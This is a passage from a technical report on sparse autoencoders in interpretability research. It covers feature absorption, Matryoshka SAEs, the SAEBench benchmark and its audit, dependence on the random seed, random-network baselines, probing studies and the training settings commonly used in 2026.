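Absorption can also make an SAE look better on the usual plot of L0 against error. The absorbing SAE in the example has the same error as the other but a lower L0, so it would count as a Pareto improvement. Some of the progress on those plots could come from SAEs that absorb more.

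### Matryoshka SAEs

One proposed remedy changes the loss so that general latents have to be useful without the specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs that contain several smaller ones, like nested Russian dolls. The trainer picks a series of sizes, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the results:

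loss = (loss with the first m₁ latents) + (loss with the first m₂ latents) + … + (loss with all latents)

Each part contains a reconstruction error and, where the encoder needs one, a sparsity penalty. The trainer can fix the sizes in advance or draw new ones at random for each batch.

The small groups can't afford a latent for every specific case, so the earliest latents tend to capture common, general features. In the earlier example, suppose the groups are latent 1 alone and both latents together. Latent 1 will represent "starts with S", which is more common than "short" and so removes more error. Leaving shrinkage aside, the loss on "short" is now:

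| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error with latent 1 only | 1 | 2 |
| Error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, both groups added | 3λ | 1.41λ |
| Total | 1 + 3λ | 2 + 1.41λ |

For any positive λ, the absorbing SAE has a lower ordinary loss than the SAE with separate latents. It has a lower Matryoshka loss only if λ is above about 0.63. A penalty that large would shrink each activation by about a third, so in most practical settings the SAE with separate latents has the lower Matryoshka loss.

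The nested groups create their own pressure on latents to mix features. In the example, suppose nine other S words occur for every "short". If latent 1 only had to reconstruct inputs by itself, its best direction would be about (0.99, 0.11), not (1, 0), because tilting slightly towards "short" reduces the average error. *SynthSAEBench* describes this kind of mixing, called hedging, as a general problem for SAEs that have fewer latents than the model has features. The smallest groups in a Matryoshka SAE have very few latents, so they should be especially prone to hedging.

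Reconstruction with the full set of latents should also get somewhat worse, because the early latents can no longer specialise entirely in what helps the full SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same latents. The order of the latents makes general features easier to keep, but many different sets of latents can satisfy that order.

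### SAEBench

By early 2025, researchers had several tests, but each new design came with its own selection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put eight of them into one package:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text with the SAE spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which new passages activate it |
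| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can classify text by properties such as topic, profession or sentiment |
| Absorption | How much of the first-letter information comes from latents other than the main ones |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its language stays French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other subjects |
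| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier that should detect professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

The team changed the absorption test so that it works at every layer and catches partial absorption. For each token, the test measures how much the main latents and the other latents each contribute along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute 3 and the others 6, the absorption score is 6 / (3 + 6), or 0.67.

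This version no longer checks whether the absorbing latents affect the model's answer. Its published filter settings are also so loose that any other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, even if its direction overlaps with the probe's only by chance. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing, and Matryoshka with a BatchTopK encoder. Each SAE was trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, the same layer throughout for each model. The SAEs had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. The team trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate, batch size, and starting encoder and decoder weights.

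Matched conditions rule out many of the differences that confused earlier comparisons, but they don't ensure that every design performed at its best. The shared learning rate was 0.0003, about four times the rate JumpReLU's developers had used, so differences between JumpReLU and TopK SAEs could still partly reflect tuning. The comparison between the Matryoshka SAE and the plain BatchTopK SAE is cleaner, because the two share an encoder and differ mainly in the loss.

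### Where the rankings disagree

On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the designs ranked as follows on loss recovered:

| Rank on loss recovered | Design | Results on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BatchTopK | Behind Matryoshka on five tests |
| 2 | TopK | Behind Matryoshka on the same five |
| 3 | JumpReLU | Behind Matryoshka on the same five |
| 4 | Gated | Worse than p-annealing on absorption |
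| 5 | Matryoshka | Best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, mainly at an L0 of 40 to 200 |
| 6 | P-annealing | Better than gated on absorption |
| 7 | ReLU | Worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but best on single-latent probing at an L0 above 200 |

Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR, but it would have looked like a failed experiment in a paper that reported only L0 and reconstruction. The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the SCR lead didn't appear on Pythia-160M. The team suggested that such a small model may not represent the tested concepts well enough. That is plausible, but the evidence for the result still comes largely from one layer of one model.

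Width had mixed effects too. Wider SAEs recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR. Every SAE trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones may also have been less fully trained.

The best L0 also varied by test. Latents were often easier to describe at a low L0, but scores on RAVEL and TPP were highest at an L0 above 400, far outside the range most researchers use. The team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

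The team declined to combine the eight results into one score. Users want different things from an SAE, and the tests have different scales and amounts of noise, so any weights would be arbitrary. The winner would often depend on the weights, since BatchTopK benefits from a heavy weight on loss recovered and Matryoshka from a heavy weight on absorption. Even equal weights would emphasise concept separation, because RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP all test for it.

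Without a combined score, however, researchers can report only the tests that suit their method. They may also have good reasons to leave a test out. *AbsTopK* (2025), for example, uses SAEBench but omits automated interpretability because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Readers still have to check which tests are missing and why.

### What artificial data can settle

All the tests on real language models cover a small number of concepts that people chose in advance. Artificial data avoids this limit because all its features are known. Earlier papers usually made their own artificial datasets. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, built activations from groups of features that occur together. Results from different datasets are hard to compare.

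*SynthSAEBench* provides a shared dataset meant to be more realistic. Its standard version represents 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features occur far more often than others. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can be present only when its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and two children of the same parent never appear together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

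Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers these features. One pairs each decoder direction with a different true direction and averages how closely they line up. The other uses F1 to test whether each latent is active when its best-matching feature is present.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, despite their poor reconstruction. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct labels. The result agrees with SAEBench and is harder to attribute to a poor choice of concepts. However, the two benchmarks aren't fully independent, because David Chanin worked on both. Two researchers behind the Matryoshka paper also worked on SAEBench.

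Matching pursuit SAEs, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before picking the best match for what remains. When the experimenters made the feature directions overlap more, reconstruction improved but recovery got worse, because the encoder was exploiting accidental overlaps. On a language model, where researchers can see reconstruction but not feature recovery, the same change would have looked like an improvement.

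Artificial data is most useful for showing that a design fails. If an SAE can't recover features that are known to be sparse directions, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a language model, whose features may not be sparse directions. Success is weaker evidence, because the artificial data may not resemble real activations. The dataset is built on the assumption that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features it should have or how strongly they should correlate. Its feature hierarchies also suit Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed for such structure.

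The developers varied several of these assumptions, including the depth of the trees, and Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead. But when features varied more in strength, the old L1 SAE lined up best with the true directions.

### Testing the tests

Chanin used the same artificial data in his 2026 audit of SAEBench, alongside two checks on real models. In one of these, he ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread shows how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of the test can separate them:

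| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Newer sparse probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These figures exclude variation between training runs, so a fair comparison of two designs needs a larger margin. The single-latent probing result matters because SAEBench used that setting for its main comparison and found that scores fell within a narrow range.

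Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. He tested SAEs at different points in their training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both tests fell as training progressed. With ten deleted, SCR scores still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. He takes this as a sign that the tests are faulty, since training should improve an SAE. Another possible explanation is that absorption increases during training, which would lower scores on a test sensitive to it.

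The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss. With ten latents, a perfect SAE, made from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. TPP scores with ten latents had almost no relation to how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The strength of these results depends on the artificial model. Across reasonable variants, the rank correlation between SCR and the directions' accuracy ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which variant is closest to a language model, so SCR is a poor guide to SAE quality there.

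This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests they won. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a 30% to 40% lead on SCR, but the lead may not reflect what the test was designed to measure. RAVEL, absorption and the recovery of known features provide better support. Chanin left the absorption test out of the audit because it is meant to diagnose one fault, not to measure overall quality.

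The audit also compared how different tests rank the same SAEs. Among four SAEs that differed greatly in design or L0, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. Among the four close Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier, the average was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. On several tests, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. A researcher who makes a small change and trains each version once could therefore easily find a test on which the new version wins.

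The most reliable test was the newer version of sparse probing, which SAEBench added after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully. Chanin suggests improving the other tests in the same way. More datasets would reduce the noise but favour properties people have already labelled, whereas much of the interest in SAEs comes from the hope that they will find features nobody thought to look for.

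## Results of 2025 and 2026 that question the training objective

Every setup described so far uses its training objective as a proxy for finding the language model's own features. If the proxy is good, the latents shouldn't depend much on chance, and an SAE trained on a language model should look very different from one trained on an untrained network. Its latents should also help people detect concepts in the model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these expectations, and most of the results were disappointing.

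### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one layer of neurons in Pythia-160M. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and the SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items, to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity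 of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, so the matching method had little effect.

The share of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. Across nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run even with many more seeds.

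Latents that recurred in more runs were easier to explain on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trained only one SAE could therefore miss latents that another run would have found.

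Overlap decreased with SAE width and k, and increased with longer training. On GPT-2, it was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. These differences may partly explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust after comparing two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common.

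Agreement between SAEs also means little if they start from the same weights. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from their shared initial weights.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between training runs and choose setups that increase it. If the same latents recur across runs, other teams can replicate findings about them, and researchers don't have to interpret a new set after each one.

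Song and colleagues measure agreement as the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This can't be compared directly with the 42% figure, because an average similarity is different from the share of pairs that pass a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement over three runs, so their result shows what tuning can achieve rather than what a typical setup produces.

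The two papers report conflicting results on which encoder is more stable. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found lower agreement for TopK than for L1 designs. The language models, widths and tuning all differed between the papers, so either ranking could be specific to its setup.

Similarity between decoder directions seems to reflect meaning. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how alike the explanations of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, had an average rating of 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Frequent latents were also more stable than rare ones. Latents active on at least 2.7% of tokens had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million.

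Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k directions, the SAE reconstructs all of them perfectly, and no two different combinations of k latents give the same activation. A known theorem then says that a suitable set of activations determines the directions uniquely, apart from their order and scale. The size of that set, for an SAE with m latents, is

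k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

In the team's toy test, with 16 features and k = 3, the number of activations sufficient for the theorem is 3 × 560², or 940,800. For 16,384 latents and k = 32, it is about 10²⁰⁰. Fewer can be enough, since the toy TopK SAEs recovered the true directions well from only 50,000 activations, with an average similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.63 for L1 SAEs. But no real training run comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, because SAEs on language models never reconstruct perfectly. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect agreement there.

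SAEs from different runs can disagree even when each has found the true features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 known features, the SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77 because their spare latents had learned different directions. Runs can also agree without finding the model's features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions on every run, whether or not they are the model's features. SAEs that all absorb "short" in the same way would also agree.

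### How much the unstable latents matter

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Across several models, widths and SAE designs, the stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the language model's predictions. The unstable latents had little effect individually and tended to activate rarely and respond to the surface form of the text.

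Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs tend to occupy the same regions of activation space. The example at the start of this report, with three directions 120 degrees apart, shows how this can happen. Suppose a second run learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's best match then has a similarity of only 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's threshold the runs share no latents. Yet both sets cover the same plane, and either can reconstruct any activation in it with at most two active latents, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

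This makes seed dependence less serious for reconstruction than the 30% and 42% figures suggest. It is less reassuring for people looking for rare features, which Song and colleagues note may be critical. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling distinct latents from several runs, without reducing explained variance.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs would score worse on networks that had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

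- **Randomised:** every weight matrix contains random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained one.
- **Randomised except for embeddings:** the model keeps its trained input vector for each token, but the other weights are random.
- **Step 0:** the model has the weights it started with before training.
- **Control:** the model is fully trained, but each token gets a new random input vector every time it appears.

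For each SAE, a language model explained 100 latents and then used the explanations to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated those latents. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models largely overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern. The trained model's lead was clearer at smaller sizes, such as Pythia-70M.

One explanation is that text is already sparse, and that a random network preserves this sparsity. Suppose a token's input vector is Dz, where z lists a few active properties and D holds their directions. If a random layer multiplies this vector by W, the result is

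W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few properties are still active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can find the new directions even though the network has learned nothing. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in the team's toy experiments random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even increase it. The control removes this structure from the input because a token no longer has a consistent vector.

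On this account, the SAE may be working correctly. A random network still carries information about which token it is processing, and the SAE finds latents for that information. Heap and colleagues blame the metrics. An automated interpretability test gives a high score to a latent that is easy to describe, whether it represents a single word or an abstract idea. They say explicitly that their result doesn't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models.

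The team measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and the results support this reply. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

The reply only partly defends the training objective, because the SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations well with just 32 active latents. Low reconstruction error therefore shows that the activations have sparse structure, but not that the language model learned it. Tests based on known concepts may be better at identifying learned structure. Heap and colleagues cite the chess experiments by Karvonen's team, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

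### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reversed this experiment by using a trained language model and restricting what the SAE could learn. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder weights and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

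| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not listed | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Classifying text with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | Not listed | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts, RAVEL (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 at an L0 of 160 |

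The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs. This holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting position, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any direction the SAE needs. If the directions were fixed and drawn uniformly, the closest of all 73,728 to a given target would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

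The fully frozen versions did much worse on some tests. The frozen decoder left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE, and it was clearly worse at editing facts. But it equalled the trained SAE at classifying text with a single latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

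The soft-frozen result could still be important for what it suggests about why different seeds produce different latents. The researchers noticed that in ordinary training the loss levels off early, while decoder directions stay close to their random starting values. They suggest, though only as a hypothesis, that SAEs may reduce the error through many small adjustments instead of learning new directions.

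A frozen baseline can also serve as a zero point for other scores. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that summarise observations of the Earth's surface. On AlphaEarth, choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions for each pixel explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components explained 70%. An SAE could therefore appear to beat principal components there without learning any directions. On Tessera, the random directions had almost no advantage over principal components, and training reduced the unexplained variance from about 47% to 8.4%.

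### Detecting known concepts

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with a task people already care about. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing, in which a simple classifier detects some property of the text. The study collected 113 datasets, whose properties ranged from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the work used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

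An SAE might help because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore included difficult conditions. They used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, mislabeled up to half of the examples, and tested probes on text that differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

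To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated a person who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. Validation data would be misleading for wrong labels and unfamiliar text, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe had no overall advantage, and it often performed worse on unfamiliar text.

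Probes did better when the SAE had a higher L0, while its width made relatively little difference. This raises doubts about an objective that treats a lower L0 as an improvement whenever the error stays the same.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including some with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

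The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a harmful request above a harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 latents fit the data and also worked on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

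Some of the relevant information was missing from the reconstructions altogether. A linear probe trained on the Gemma Scope reconstructions instead of the real activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples. As with feature occlusion, the objective may have favoured longer directions over those the task needed.

After these and other negative results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It didn't consider its own experiment sufficient reason for this, but it was concerned that SAEs had clearly beaten good baselines in so few cases. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". It recommended that researchers who continue with SAEs spend much less effort on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction and more on specific faults, citing the Matryoshka SAE's progress on absorption as an encouraging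 example.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what their result means for SAEs. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. It may instead be a simple concept that the SAE failed to learn. There is also no particular reason to expect a sparse probe to favor latents for real signs of harm over latents for accidental patterns. The team came to doubt its original assumption that a very good SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

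### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these experiments tested the wrong use. Much of the hope for SAEs is that they will discover concepts no one has labelled yet, which a linear probe cannot do.

Both studies contain some support for this. While building its datasets, the DeepMind team found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running its comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from an SAE in a way the results don't show. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that judged grammar about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known dataset, because many of those labels were wrong.

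But Kantamneni and colleagues found this kind of dataset problem without an SAE, by looking at which pieces of general text most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Their method requires a labelled dataset, so it doesn't replace an SAE when there are no labels. Smith and colleagues mention early signs that SAEs can help people audit models and form hypotheses about text, but their own finding was about a dataset rather than the language model.

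Both studies mostly measured detection, so they provide little evidence for or against using SAEs for discovery. Seed dependence is a bigger problem for discovery than for detection, because someone looking for a known concept can see when no latent matches it, but someone looking for unknown problems can't tell what a different seed would have revealed.

### What each encoder assumes about concepts

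The choice of encoder also affects which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute and other groups, make the argument in four steps:

1. Each latent is active in some region of activation space and silent elsewhere.
2. A latent represents one concept cleanly only if this region contains the activations in which the concept is present and excludes the rest.
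3. The encoder's formula limits the shapes that the region can have.
4. An encoder can therefore isolate only those concepts whose activations fit one of its available shapes.

A ReLU latent is active when w·x + c is above zero, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both encoders therefore rely on a flat boundary to separate each concept from all the others. TopK ranks latents against one another, so the region where a latent is active consists of wedges that spread out from a point, which suits concepts that differ in angle.

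If three concepts lie along one direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, no flat boundary can separate the middle one from the other two. TopK can't isolate it either, because doubling an activation (measured from the decoder's offset) doubles every latent's output and leaves their ranking unchanged. A single ReLU latent could still preserve the information, with activations of 1, 2 and 3 for the three concepts. But no latent would be active for only the middle one, so a person reading the latents might miss it.

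TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five artificial clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

The team then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which makes different assumptions. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ, where λ is a scaling factor, to get a score for each latent, then applies sparsemax to the scores. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the outputs add up to 1. With λ = 1, squared distances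 of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 give latent activations of 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so two latents are active. Squared distances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2 give 1, 0 and 0, so only one latent is active.

In a two-dimensional test, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified one cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, their scores stayed below about 0.5. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. Its latents were also the most selective for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten kinds of object in an image model.

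These tests favor SpaDE over ordinary SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition allows several features to be present at once. The image SAEs had only 200 latents, and the experiments didn't include a large language model. The results therefore support the claim that different encoders miss different concepts, but they don't show how many of a language model's concepts an encoder would miss.

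*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work, argues that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity can't show which SAE extracts concepts better, because two encoders can reach the same error and L0 while finding different concepts. If so, evidence from different papers is harder to combine. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, found that differences in design assumptions, evaluation goals and experimental settings complicate conclusions about how well SAEs work.

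Even for a concept whose shape is known, there may be more than one reasonable set of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. An SAE based on directions could cover that circle with three latents 120 degrees apart, whose strengths change gradually from one day to the next, so no latent would represent a single day. An SAE based on points could have seven latents, one for each day. Both could reconstruct the days accurately.

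## How a setup is chosen in 2026

Many people train an SAE to learn something about a model rather than to study SAEs, and they take most of their settings from a library, a released SAE or an earlier paper. For example, one of them might want an SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Layer 12 is near the middle of the model, and several groups have published SAE experiments there.

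### Downloading an SAE instead

A practitioner may not need to train a sparse autoencoder, because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of trained ones, in 2024. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* introduced the suite along with online demos that let people explore latents without writing code.

Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, kept most of the first suite's training method but changed the loss. The new sparsity penalty aims at a chosen L0:

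penalty = λ × (2 / target) × (L0 − target)²

According to the paper, the factor 2/target gives this penalty roughly the same slope as an ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. But the printed formula gives four times that slope, so anyone who copies it should retune λ.

A second penalty acts on latents that are active too often, which is the known weakness of JumpReLU. An aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also used a form of Matryoshka loss, which *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* justifies by its effect on absorption. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team further trained the base models' finished SAEs on responses from the chat models. Unlike the first suite, the release includes SAEs trained with different random seeds, for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers.

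A released suite is the better choice when it covers the model and the question is about the model. Using one avoids the work of training, and other researchers can check a finding on the same latents. DeepMind also trained its SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data, which outsiders don't have. Training a new SAE makes sense for a model without a suite, for specialised text, or for an L0 that nobody has released. For all but four layers of each model, Gemma Scope 2 offers single-layer SAEs only at target L0 values of 10 and 100.

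### The usual choices

A practitioner who does train an SAE will probably consult *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for the open-source training library SAELens. It warns that the library's default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs and suggests copying the settings of a published one as a starting point. Copying is convenient, but it spreads settings to models they haven't been tested on.

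| Decision | Usual choice | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BatchTopK or JumpReLU | SAELens | Published comparisons |
| L0 | 100 or less | SAELens, released SAEs | Library default and habit |
| Width | 8 to 64 times the activation's dimensions | Earlier papers | Habit |
| Tokens | 100 million to 1 billion | Earlier papers, available compute | Habit, although scaling laws exist |
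| Learning rate | 0.00005 to 0.0003 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SAEBench | Limited searches, then habit |
| Batch size | 4,096 | Anthropic, SAELens | Habit |
| Starting weights | Encoder is the transpose of the decoder | Anthropic, Gao and colleagues | Ablation |
| Dead latents | AuxK | Gao and colleagues | Ablation |
| Order of activations | Shuffled | Bricken and colleagues | Judgement |
| Numerical precision | 32 bits | SAELens | Library example |

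### The encoder

SAELens calls BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the Matryoshka version of BatchTopK "state-of-the-art", and labels L1, TopK and gated SAEs "legacy". It recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. BatchTopK is easy to train, while JumpReLU may be slightly better. Google DeepMind's original version of JumpReLU needs more tuning and, ideally, at least 2 billion training tokens. Anthropic's version, which uses a tanh penalty, is easier to train but has more settings.

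For anyone copying Anthropic's recipe, the library also settles an ambiguity in the original note, because its example starts the threshold itself at 0.1.

The recommendation is based on the comparisons described in earlier sections, which had uneven tuning and conflicting measures. It is a reasonable default, but other practitioners weigh the options differently. In *Training SAEs*, a page of practical advice, Stevens (2025) recommends the Matryoshka loss because it "learns much better features in my experience". According to SAELens, Matryoshka SAEs do score best on many measures, but they risk hedging when the inner groups are very narrow.

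### How many latents should be active

With BatchTopK, the practitioner chooses L0 directly. SAELens defaults to 100. Most papers treat L0 as a matter of taste and report results over a range of values.

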